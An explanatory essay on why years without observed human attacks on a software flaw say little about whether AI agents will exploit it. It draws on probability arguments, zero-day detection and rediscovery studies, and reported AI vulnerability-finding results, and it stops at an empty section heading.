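# Inferring AI attack risk from the absence of observed human attacks

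## The argument from missing attacks and its four premises

In computer security, the argument from missing attacks is the inference that a weakness poses little risk because nobody has seen skilled people attack it. People apply it to old flaws in software and infrastructure. Now that AI models can break into computer networks, people also argue that AI will probably leave a weakness alone if human attackers have left it alone for years.

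In an invented example, four hundred clinics each run their own copy of the same booking program. For nine years the program has had a flaw that lets anyone who sends a clinic's copy a certain malformed booking request read and change all of that clinic's patient records. A consultant finds the flaw while reviewing the code and reports it to the small company that makes the program. The company's manager looks for past attacks, finds none, and decides that the repair can wait. The manager reasons that if the flaw were dangerous, somebody would have used it by now, and that an AI system will do no better than hackers have in nine years.

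Security professionals make the same argument. The security company Root Evidence (2026) wrote in April that attackers have only ever exploited 1 to 2 per cent of the flaws in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The company granted that AI will almost certainly speed up the discovery of flaws, but argued that discovery is not what limits attackers. Security teams have relied on a milder version of the argument in their everyday work. According to TechRadar's *AI tools have made vulnerability exploitation faster and easier*, they assumed they had time to respond when a flaw was complex and nobody had published a way to exploit it.

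Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the threat was growing because attackers can now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously put up with. Horne and Root Evidence agree that AI finds flaws faster, but they disagree about whether the difficulty of finding flaws was what had kept attackers away.

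### Basic vocabulary

The fault in the booking program is a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities. A clinic whose receptionists all share one password therefore has a vulnerability even if its code has no faults.

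An exploit is a working method, usually a program, for making use of a vulnerability. In the clinic example, the faulty code is the vulnerability and the malformed request is the exploit. A person can know about a vulnerability without having an exploit for it. For example, someone who reads in the consultant's report that the program mishandles some requests still has to work out which request opens the records.

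A zero-day is a vulnerability not yet known to the people who could fix it. The clinic flaw was a zero-day for nine years, until the consultant's report arrived. It could still do harm after that. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) notes that attackers also target well-known vulnerabilities, because many owners have not installed the fix.

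A latent vulnerability is one that has existed for a long time without any known attack on it. The clinic flaw was latent both before and after the report, because the term describes the record of attacks, regardless of who knows about the flaw.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to plan and carry out a task over many steps, with or without a person directing it. The tools may be a web browser, a command line or a program that scans networks for open ports. A criminal could tell such an agent to look for badly protected medical servers and leave it running overnight.

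### The four premises

The manager's reasoning, spelled out, needs four premises:

1. If the flaw were usable, skilled people would have found it.
2. Those who found it would have used it.
3. Somebody would have seen them use it.
4. AI agents face the same limits as those people.

The manager reasons backwards through premises 1 to 3. Nobody saw an attack, so nobody made one. That means nobody found the flaw, so human attackers cannot use it. Premise 4 extends this conclusion to AI. The reasoning is valid if each premise is certain, but it weakens quickly if the premises are only likely. Suppose that each of the first three has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. A usable flaw then has a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of leading to an attack that somebody notices. In the other 49 per cent of cases, nobody notices an attack, just as with a harmless flaw.

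To say that skilled people would have found the flaw is to assume that skilled people looked. For a web browser with a billion users the assumption is plausible. A booking program in 400 clinics may have had no outside reader in nine years except the consultant. Looking may not be enough either, because a flaw need not sit in one place. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* recalls a case from Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, in which three subtle details, all of them there for a long time, combined to let outsiders run their own code. Anyone who checked the details singly could have passed over all three. (AI has changed the search as well: the NCSC says that a forgotten key which might once have gone unnoticed for years now turns up in minutes.)

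The consultant, who found the flaw and reported it instead of using it, is a counterexample to the second premise. Less honest finders may hold back too, perhaps because they have no buyer for patient records or are afraid of prison. Root Evidence offers two explanations for the many flaws that attackers ignore. Attackers may prefer the tools and routes they already have, or there may be too few attackers to exploit every flaw. The company adds that the data is clear "whatever the reason", but the reason matters a good deal for a forecast about AI agents, because both explanations concern the attackers rather than whether the flaws work.

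Whether an attack is noticed depends on what it does. Victims of ransomware find out because their files are locked and the attacker demands payment. A thief who copies patient records leaves the originals in place, so a clinic where nobody reads the server logs would notice nothing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security observes that states and competent criminals are generally better than others at hiding their identities, their goals and even their victims, so the record is likely to be thinnest for the most capable attackers. The figure of 1 to 2 per cent has the same problem. Root Evidence takes it from reports by, and conversations with, companies that investigate break-ins, and these companies mostly learn of an attack when a victim notices something and calls them.

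The "limits" in the fourth premise include human attackers' limited skill, working hours, money and patience for trying thousands of variants of a request. They also include fear of arrest and lack of interest, because these have also kept people from attacking. An AI agent could share some of these limits and be free of others, and the premise holds for the clinics only if the agent shares the ones that protected them.

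### An impossible attack and a rare one

People who use the argument often fail to distinguish between two conclusions, that the attack cannot be done and that it will be rare. Both are consistent with nine years without an attack, and the difference mattered little for the manager's purposes last year, but the two conclusions depend on different facts.

NIST keeps those facts apart. Its guide tells organisations to estimate first how likely it is that someone will start an attack, then how likely it is that the attack, once started, does harm, and only then to combine the two. The guide leaves the method of combining them open. The simplest is to multiply:

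chance of a harmful attack = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt works

Suppose, for simplicity, that two versions of the booking program each face at most one attempt a year. In version A, the flaw is easy to exploit but almost nobody is interested, so the chance of an attempt is 1 per cent and an attempt works 90 per cent of the time. In version B, many attackers are interested but the defences are good, so the chance of an attempt is 90 per cent and an attempt works 1 per cent of the time. The yearly risk is 0.9 per cent in both. Then a new kind of attacker arrives, no more skilled than the old ones but far more numerous, and the chance of an attempt becomes 90 per cent for both versions.

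| | Risk per year before | Risk per year after |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: open flaw, few attempts | 0.9% | 81% |
| Version B: good defences, many attempts | 0.9% | 0.9% |

In version A, the attack was always possible, although the prediction that it would be rare was correct. The program did not change when the risk rose ninetyfold.

An attack that cannot be done has a success rate of zero, whoever tries it. NIST gives the example of SQL injection, which slips database commands into the forms on a website. An organisation without a database has nothing to fear from it. The clinic equivalent would be a fault in a feature that the company had removed from every installed copy, so that no request could reach it. The success rate would still be zero for a new kind of attacker, such as an AI agent. The manager could establish this by examining the program, without consulting the record of attacks,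 but the conclusion holds only while the system stays as it is. NIST warns that any risk assessment is valid for a limited time, because systems, their surroundings and the threats to them all change.

A flaw may be exploitable even if no person has managed to exploit it. Suppose the exploit for the clinic flaw takes half a million tries, each a little different, with some judgement needed after every failure. No human attacker would sit through that for a set of appointment books. There would be no attacks on record, just as if the flaw were unreachable, but the reason would be limited human patience rather than anything in the program.

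Attacks on weak systems are normally rare. The security researcher Cormac Herley compared the numbers of users and attackers in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014). About two billion people used the internet at the time. Even if two million of them had been attackers, users would have outnumbered attackers by a thousand to one, so most users could not have had a persistent attacker of their own. Most people also ignored most security advice and came to no regular harm, which is hard to explain if every open weakness draws an attack. Herley concluded that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted". He was writing about criminals who want money, and he argued that they predictably pass over targets when an attack would cost more than it brings in.

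If that is the clinics' situation, they are safe because of facts about attackers: how many there are, what resources an attack takes and what they want. If a new kind of attacker resembles the old ones in all these respects, the attack will stay rare. But the resemblance needs separate evidence, because the new attacker was absent for most of the nine quiet years.

### The people behind the record

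The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sorts human attackers by motive. Criminals want money, and range from lone fraudsters to organised groups with their own planning and support functions. States pursue geopolitical aims, such as by spying or disrupting critical systems, and are often the most sophisticated attackers. Terrorist groups act from a violent ideology and often rely on widely available tools that take little skill. Insiders work for the organisation they attack, often have a grievance, and are especially dangerous because they are already inside its defences. Hobbyists, whom the Centre calls thrill-seekers, break in for the satisfaction of it. The Centre also lists hacktivists, who attack for a political or social cause and are generally less skilled than states or organised criminals.

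These groups differ in motive and skill, so there may be no recorded attacks even if none of them has found the flaw unusable. An intelligence service could probably write an exploit for the booking program, but it might care only about one clinic where a minister is a patient, and it would try to hide the theft. A terrorist group might want to disrupt 400 clinics but not know how. A resentful receptionist can open the patient records with an ordinary password and needs no exploit.

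### What AI agents can do in late 2026

The strongest current evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than an earlier AISI test network, and its builders had planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's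 safeguards against misuse were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

How capable such agents are is a separate question from how far they share the limits of human attackers. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that an advantage over people in speed, scale, scope or sophistication is enough to make an agent useful to an attacker. Martin reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to the agency, current agent programs are faster than people working without them, search more exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run at scale. However, they exploit weaknesses that are not new and use tools that a typical attacker could already get. They are also noisy and therefore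 easy to detect, though the agency warns that this may change if later programs prioritise stealth.

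## How much a record without attacks can prove

Nine years without a known attack are some evidence that the clinic flaw is harmless. The strength of that evidence depends on v (for "visible attack"), the chance that, if the flaw were usable, somebody would have attacked it and somebody else would have noticed. The manager never estimated v. Premises 1 to 3 together amount to the claim that v is close to 100 per cent.

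Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what follows from any other value. Let p be the chance the manager would have given to the flaw being usable before looking at the record. A harmless flaw always goes with a quiet record. A usable flaw goes with one only if no visible attack happens, which has a chance of 1 − v. So:

chance that the flaw is usable, given the silence = p(1 − v) / [p(1 − v) + (1 − p)]

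Suppose the manager starts undecided, at 50 per cent. If v is 20 per cent, the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the bottom is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so nine years without an observed attack lower the manager's estimate only to 44 per cent. If v is 95 per cent, the same record lowers it to 5 per cent. If v is 51 per cent, as it was with the three premises at 80 per cent each, the estimate falls to 33 per cent.

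| Chance of a visible attack if the flaw is usable (v) | Starting from 50% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 94% |
| 51% | 33% | 90% |
| 95% | 5% | 49% |

The right-hand column is for someone with better information, such as the consultant, who has read the code and is 95 per cent sure that the flaw works. Even the strongest attack-free record in the table lowers that probability only to about 50 per cent. If the consultant uses the flaw to open the records on a test copy of the program, p is 100 per cent and no attack-free record can lower it. Such a record is then evidence only about how often people attack.

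### Absence as evidence

Absence of evidence is evidence of absence, and the familiar slogan that denies this is false if taken literally. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, gives a short proof. The probability of a hypothesis before looking for a sign is a weighted average of its probability after seeing the sign and its probability after failing to see it, so if seeing the sign would raise the probability, failing to see it must lower it. The essay adds that the drop can be tiny when the sign was unlikely to appear anyway, as in the first row of the table.

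Some philosophers set a stricter standard and count absence as evidence only when people had strong reason to expect a trace. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this does not fit the sciences of the distant past, where researchers argue from missing traces even though they seldom expect to find a trace of any given event. Brewer argues that such arguments are useful because they help researchers organize their investigation of the auxiliary hypotheses behind them. For the clinics, these would include that somebody kept server logs and that somebody outside the company had read the code. This is good advice about what to check next, but a manager deciding whether to postpone a repair still needs a value for v.

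The length of a record without attacks is not enough to determine v, because the same cause may prevent attacks in every year. If a usable flaw had a 20 per cent chance of leading to a visible attack each year, independently of other years, the chance of nine years without one would be only 13 per cent (0.8 to the power of nine), and the manager's estimate would fall from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. But suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that no capable attacker ever takes an interest in booking programs for clinics. Then v can never exceed 20 per cent, and the manager's estimate can never fall below 44 per cent, however many years pass without an attack.

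### The rule of three

The evidence is stronger if somebody has counted the attempts. Suppose the company had invited people to attack the booking program, and all 1,000 of their attempts had failed. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper that recommends the rule to surgeons, credits it to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. A surgeon whose new technique has harmed none of the first 100 patients should ask how high the rate of harm could still be, rather than call the technique safe.

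The derivation takes three steps:

1. If each try succeeds with probability q, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.
2. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of q at which such a run of failures would have only a 5 per cent chance: (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n.

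After 1,000 failures the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. No human tester would care much about the difference between 0.3 per cent and zero. But AI agents that made a million tries at that rate would succeed 3,000 times. To lower the limit to one success in a million tries, the company would need about three million failures.

The 3,000 is a ceiling, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against feeding such ceilings into later decisions, where a figure chosen for caution can backfire. The paper recommends putting everything one knows into the starting probabilities and using the full range of results. It also points out that starting points meant to be neutral can give conflicting advice. The clinic example shows how large the conflict can be. Three people watch the same 1,000 failures and then estimate the chance that the next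 million tries, made under the same conditions, include at least one success:

| Belief before the 1,000 failures | Chance of a success in the next million tries |
|---|---|
| Every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 99.9% |
| 50% that the flaw is unreachable; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 0.1% |
| 50% that the flaw is unreachable; otherwise one try in 100,000 works | 50% |

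The first person assumes from the start that the success rate is above zero, and so feels certain that a million tries would find something. The second accepts that the flaw may be unreachable, and thinks a reachable one would almost surely have been found within 1,000 tries. The third expects 1,000 tries to miss a reachable flaw 99 per cent of the time, and so learns almost nothing from the failures. The third belief is the sensible one for a flaw that takes a very large number of tries to find, and a better estimate would have to come from studying the program.

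The rule can also exaggerate danger. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the overestimate compounds when people combine several probabilities. If an attack needs two separate steps and each has failed 1,000 times, multiplying their upper limits gives nine successes in a million. That figure is right only if both rates are at their upper limits, so it is more cautious than its stated 95 per cent confidence level implies.

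### Tries that nobody counted

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, the rule requires independent events, only two possible outcomes, and a constant probability. Unlike coin tosses, attacks on software mostly don't meet these conditions.

Attackers copy one another. If the 1,000 tries were ten methods used a hundred times each, and a method that fails once always fails, then the company has in effect seen only ten tries. The upper limit is then 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent (the shortcut gives 30 per cent, because it is less accurate for small numbers). The number of runs can also overstate how much searching AI agents do, because a million runs of one model may all miss the same method and fail, or all find the same one and succeed.

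The probability of success may not stay constant either. The 0.3 per cent is a limit on the success rate of the people who tried. Applying it to AI agents assumes premise 4, that an agent's attempt is no more likely to succeed than a person's.

The manager's most basic difficulty is that nobody knows n, the number of attempts. A surgeon can look up how many operations the hospital has performed, but the manager knows only that there are no recorded successes. A failed attempt on a clinic leaves at most an odd line in a server log, and no clinic has a reason to report it.

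Security companies do count some attempts, using decoy computers that they put on the internet for attackers to find. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, shows which known flaws people tried to exploit on such decoys in a given week. But decoys record only a small share of attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the security company VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited. VulnCheck's own decoys, which run real vulnerable software, recorded attacks on 61 of them, or 12 per cent. A decoy also has to run the software that the attacker is after, and a security company is unlikely to choose a booking program with 400 users.

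So n may well be zero. In that case (1 − q)ⁿ equals 1 for every value of q, and the upper limit on the success rate is 100 per cent. The nine years don't change this, because the formula includes the number of tries but not the time over which they could have happened.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

Researchers can test premise 3, that somebody would have seen an attack, more directly. After a flaw becomes public and they learn what an exploit for it looks like, they can search old data for earlier uses.

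Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, did this at Symantec, an antivirus company. Their main source was a log of programs downloaded on 11 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share the data. From February 2008 the log took in every program file, harmless or malicious, about 300 million different files in all. When Symantec later identified a malicious file as an exploit for a particular flaw, the researchers looked up the first date on which the file appeared in the log. If that date came before the public disclosure of the flaw, they counted a zero-day attack. (They ended the zero-day period at public disclosure because outsiders can rarely establish when the maker of the software first learned of a flaw.)

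The search turned up 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. For 11 of them, the researchers found no earlier report of a zero-day attack. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days. Most were small. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and attacks on four flaws each appeared on only one machine. Large attacks can also go unnoticed for a time, as the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

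Other people had noticed seven of the 18 zero-day attacks, or 39 per cent. If those 18 are typical, premise 3 has a 39 per cent chance of holding. Even if premises 1 and 2 were certain, silence would then lower the manager's estimate only from 50 per cent to 38 per cent.

The 39 per cent comes from attacks between 2008 and 2011, and detection has changed since. It may also be too high, because the method could find only exploits that Symantec eventually identified. An exploit that nobody ever recognised would appear in neither the old reports nor the new search. The search also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts already knew about, including some used in attacks through websites, hidden in PDF files or aimed at very few targets.

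The longest of these attacks lasted 30 months, far less than the clinics' nine years, but the log covered only four years, so it could not have shown a nine-year attack. Bilge and Dumitras call their durations lower bounds. More importantly, each period ended when the flaw was disclosed, and disclosure did not expose the earlier attacks. Eleven of them stayed unreported until the two researchers went looking, months or years after the flaws became public.

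The newest full-year count of zero-days, flaws that attackers used before a fix was public, comes from Google. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google's earlier figures for 2024 and 2023 were 75 and 98, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), and Charrier and colleagues note that their numbers can change as past incidents come to light. The revisions are small, so either investigators now find most zero-day attacks quickly, or the attacks they miss at first tend to stay hidden.

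Google's analysts treat their count of 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as incomplete. Of these, 14 were in edge devices, the routers and security appliances at the border of a network. The analysts think the true number is higher, because most such devices cannot run the software that detects intruders. They also found that browsers had fallen to under 10 per cent of the total, either because browsers have become harder to attack or because attackers have become better at hiding. Either would lower the count. Even when investigators see an attack, they often cannot tell who made it. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), Google could attribute only 42 of the 90.

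Google's published figures for 2026 run to August. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company attributed the year's rise in exploited flaws to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". This finding covers only detected zero-days. If AI were helping careful attackers find and quietly use new ones, those would be the last to be counted.

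How many attacks people see also depends on who is watching. Garrity lists 79 organisations that were the first to report an attack on at least one of the 495 flaws. Patchstack was first for 70, more than any other. It is one of three organisations that began cataloguing many more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, the website software, and Garrity links the sharp rise in known exploited flaws since 2024 to their work. Part of that rise may therefore reflect better records rather than more attacks, and software that no such organisation watches can look safer than it is.

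The dates in these lists have a similar weakness. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 55 of the 495 flaws had been public for at least four years when the first evidence of an attack appeared. Some attackers may have waited that long, but others may have started early and gone unseen, since, as Garrity notes, evidence often surfaces well after a flaw becomes public.

### Why spies stay hidden longer than extortionists

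An extortionist announces the attack to get paid, but a spy has reason to stay hidden, because a victim who notices will shut the spy out and may discover the exploit, which the spy could otherwise use on somebody else. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that in break-ins investigated by Mandiant, a Google company, intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days across all cases and 122 days in espionage cases. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden back door that spies install on network devices, stayed for nearly 400 days.

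Spies also choose places where few people look. BRICKSTORM runs in the memory of devices that have little storage and no room for security software, so investigators find few traces afterwards. Organisations commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so when a victim discovers an intruder who arrived 400 days ago, the record of how the intruder got in is gone. If the intruder used an unknown flaw, the victim may never learn of it, and no attack on that flaw will be recorded even though the victim found the intruder.

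Extortionists can also stay hidden until they demand payment. In 2025 a group broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs. Charrier and colleagues date the first use of the flaw to 9 August at the latest, but the emails demanding payment began in late September. For about seven weeks, these victims had no more reason for alarm than companies that had not been attacked. Victims often learn of an intrusion from outsiders. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the median time to discovery was nine days for organisations that detected an intrusion themselves and 25 days for those that heard of it from somebody else.

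Like Root Evidence's figure, all these medians leave out the attacks that nobody has noticed.

The manager should therefore estimate v separately for each kind of attack. The manager would probably have heard of a ransom demand at even one clinic, so nine years without news of one are good evidence that there was none. Theft is harder to detect. Suppose that the clinic keeps its logs for 90 days and that, if the flaw is usable, a thief certainly copied the records once, on a random day in the nine years. Even a manager who read every line and could recognise the malformed request would have only a 2.7 per cent chance of finding that theft, because the logs would probably no longer cover the day it happened. Finding nothing would lower the manager's probability that the flaw is usable from 50 per cent to 49.

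## Whether skilled people had really looked

Premise 1 is that skilled people would have found the clinic flaw if it were usable. The manager cannot test this on a booking program that only one outsider has read, but researchers can test it on famous programs. They count how often separate searchers find the same flaw, and they run AI models over code that people have studied for decades. In these tests, a program's age matters less than how people have searched it.

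### Why old code keeps serious flaws

Reviewers check only a small part of what a program can do. Each point where a program can go one of two ways may double the number of possible paths, so 30 such points in a row can give about a billion. Reviewers have to choose which paths to follow, and the natural choice is often wrong. According to *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, flaws tend not to be in the obvious security code, such as the code that stores passwords. Researchers find them by following outside data to wherever the program processes it, which may be the code that draws fonts.

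A reviewer can also correctly judge a line of code harmless, only for later changes to make it dangerous. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026), describes an example in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. A programmer made a mistake in 2003 that became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code around it. The vulnerability then remained in the code for 16 years.

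FFmpeg is also one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Much of that testing is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. The FFmpeg mistake has an effect only when a single video frame has more than 65,000 separate pieces. Real video uses a handful per frame, and random files almost never exceed 65,000. A fuzzer can therefore run the faulty lines millions of times without a crash.

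Where people aim a fuzzer can matter more than how long they run it. For 27 years, OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a flaw that let outsiders crash a machine over the network. Only two out of about 4.3 billion possible values triggered it, so a billion random tries had a 37 per cent chance of hitting one. Niels Provos, who added the faulty code in 1998, describes in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) how an AI model, with some steering, wrote a fuzzer for the faulty function and tried the possible values in seconds. Somebody could have done the same years earlier, but Provos already knew which function to test.

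Some flaws don't cause a crash. Carlini and colleagues note that fuzzers have trouble finding logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, because the program never does anything that a tool can easily recognise as forbidden. The clinic flaw may well be of this kind, since the program responds to the malformed request by sending out patient records and then keeps running. A fuzzer could therefore send the right request without reporting a flaw.

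Someone also has to decide that a program is worth the effort. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that both good engineering and "a scarcity of elite attention" have protected software. Experts put up with learning how fonts are laid out in memory because this helps them break into browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. The essay adds that plenty of important parts of unglamorous software "have never even seen a fuzzer".

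Even where testers do pay attention, more of the same testing helps less and less. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2005) cites an argument by Brady and colleagues that returns diminish quickly in large systems once testers have removed the most obvious bugs. Ten more years of the same tests may therefore add little to what the first year showed.

### How often two people find the same flaw

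If skilled people reliably found the flaws in a program, two groups that searched it separately would find mostly the same ones. Suppose one group finds 100 flaws, and a second group independently finds 10 of those 100. If the 100 are a fair sample of all the flaws in the program, the second group has found about 10 per cent of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The share of flaws that a second party also finds is called the rediscovery rate, and it is the closest thing to a measurement of premise 1.

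In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 records of flaws in four well-known products and counted a rediscovery when two different parties had reported the same flaw. Nearly all the flaws were rated high or critical in severity.

| Product | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
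| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low, because the count covers only the time between the first report and the public fix. After that, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable. It rests on two cases, and the project's records credit only one of the two finders of its most famous flaw, Heartbleed.

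In the same year, Ablon and Bogart (2017) reported much lower numbers in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and had data from 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits from a private group that finds flaws and keeps them secret. In the median year, outsiders found and published 5.76 per cent of the flaws the group held. The figure was 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over all 14 years. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after the group found it, and a quarter of the flaws took more than 9.5 years.

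Herr and colleagues disputed RAND's figures, especially the one for 90 days. In their own data, a second finder had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws within three months. They added that RAND's sample was small, that only 61 per cent of its entries had accurate dates, and that outsiders could not check it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also called RAND's data potentially idiosyncratic. Brown, a practitioner whose company, Exodus, had supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law enforcement customer, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average exploit lasts closer to one year.

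Much of the gap arises because the two teams measured different things. Herr and colleagues measured how often two parties report the same flaw to its maker. People who report flaws often use similar tools, and the easiest flaws attract several reports. RAND measured how often the public finds flaws that a specialist group already knows about, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than the public does, with different methods. Fuzzing, for example, often turns up different flaws than reading code does. Both sets of numbers could therefore be accurate for the groups they cover.

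The evidence also conflicts on whether more severe flaws are more likely to be rediscovered. Bugcrowd, which connects software makers with paid flaw hunters, gave Herr and colleagues a rediscovery rate of 16.9 per cent for its most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent for the next level down. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium (the code behind Chrome) and Firefox, found that hunters rediscovered more severe flaws more often than less severe ones.

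All these rates are low for the manager's purposes. Android's 21.9 per cent is the highest in the table. If that is the chance that one more search by skilled people catches a particular flaw, and the search finds nothing, the manager's estimate that the clinic flaw is usable falls only from 50 per cent to 44 per cent under Bayes' rule. At RAND's yearly rate, a year without a discovery lowers it to 49 per cent.

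RAND's sample is also evidence against inferring safety from the absence of known attacks. A skilled group had already found every flaw in the sample and had an exploit for each, yet for years the public had no sign that the flaws existed. Anyone who assumed during that time that a flaw was harmless because nobody was known to have found it would have been wrong about every flaw in the sample.

Discoveries can also bunch together. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for about two years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently found it and reported it within days of each other. The flaw can't have been very hard to find once people looked in the right place, so the two years without a report mostly show that few people had been looking there.

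### Anthropic's search of old code

In early 2026, Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, on software that experts had studied for many years. They put a copy of each program in an isolated container and, in effect, told the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Separate runs then focused on different files, starting with the most likely. The model read the code, guessed what might go wrong and ran the program to test the guess. Finally, another copy of the model judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

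The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw came from about 1,000 such runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but finding such a flaw also means paying for the unsuccessful runs because, as Carlini and colleagues stress, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw came from a similar search of several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000 and also found other important flaws in FFmpeg.

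The same method found a worse flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system common on servers. For 17 years, anyone on the internet could have taken complete control of a FreeBSD machine that shared files through the NFS service. The model also wrote a working exploit for the flaw. Carlini and colleagues conclude from this case that an AI model can go through essentially every important file, including those that people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before". Such a file goes unchecked if every expert makes that assumption.

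### The case for long scrutiny

The OpenBSD search also gives the manager some support. After 1,000 runs, the most serious flaw found let an attacker crash a machine, but not take it over or read its files. OpenBSD's developers have spent decades hunting for flaws, and one would expect this result if they had removed the worst of them. The FFmpeg flaw was not critical either, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The FreeBSD flaw makes these results less reassuring, since FreeBSD is also old, widely used and open for everyone to read.

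The results for curl, a data-transfer program, at first seemed even more reassuring. Every Mac includes curl, and thousands of Windows programs use its code. In May 2026 Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in it. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reviewed them with the project's security team, and they accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that countless people afterwards repeated the claim that curl is among the most reviewed and most fuzzed code there is.

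But more searching found more flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a community effort that followed the first scan led to fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, a record for one curl release. Four were of medium severity and 14 of low, and one had been in the code since March 2001. In early October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the 14 October release would fix 22 more. One was rated high, a rating the project had given only twice before since 2021. The announcement leaves open whether AI helped to find it. Three such flaws in more than five years is still a good record for code in so many devices, so the scrutiny has probably worked. But people who took the first scan as proof that curl had almost nothing left to find were repeating the manager's mistake, and they had only one search to go on where the manager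 had nine years.

Anthropic's overall total deserves more caution than the individual cases. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they had identified thousands of further flaws of high or critical severity. Human experts had by then reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89 per cent of them. However, the 198 were not a random sample, because Anthropic sends the most severe reports to its experts first. Software makers had also fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws. A program's maintainers can also be stricter than hired reviewers. Stenberg writes that curl's maintainers accepted five of a batch of 45 AI-generated reports as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

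### Smaller models and the same flaws

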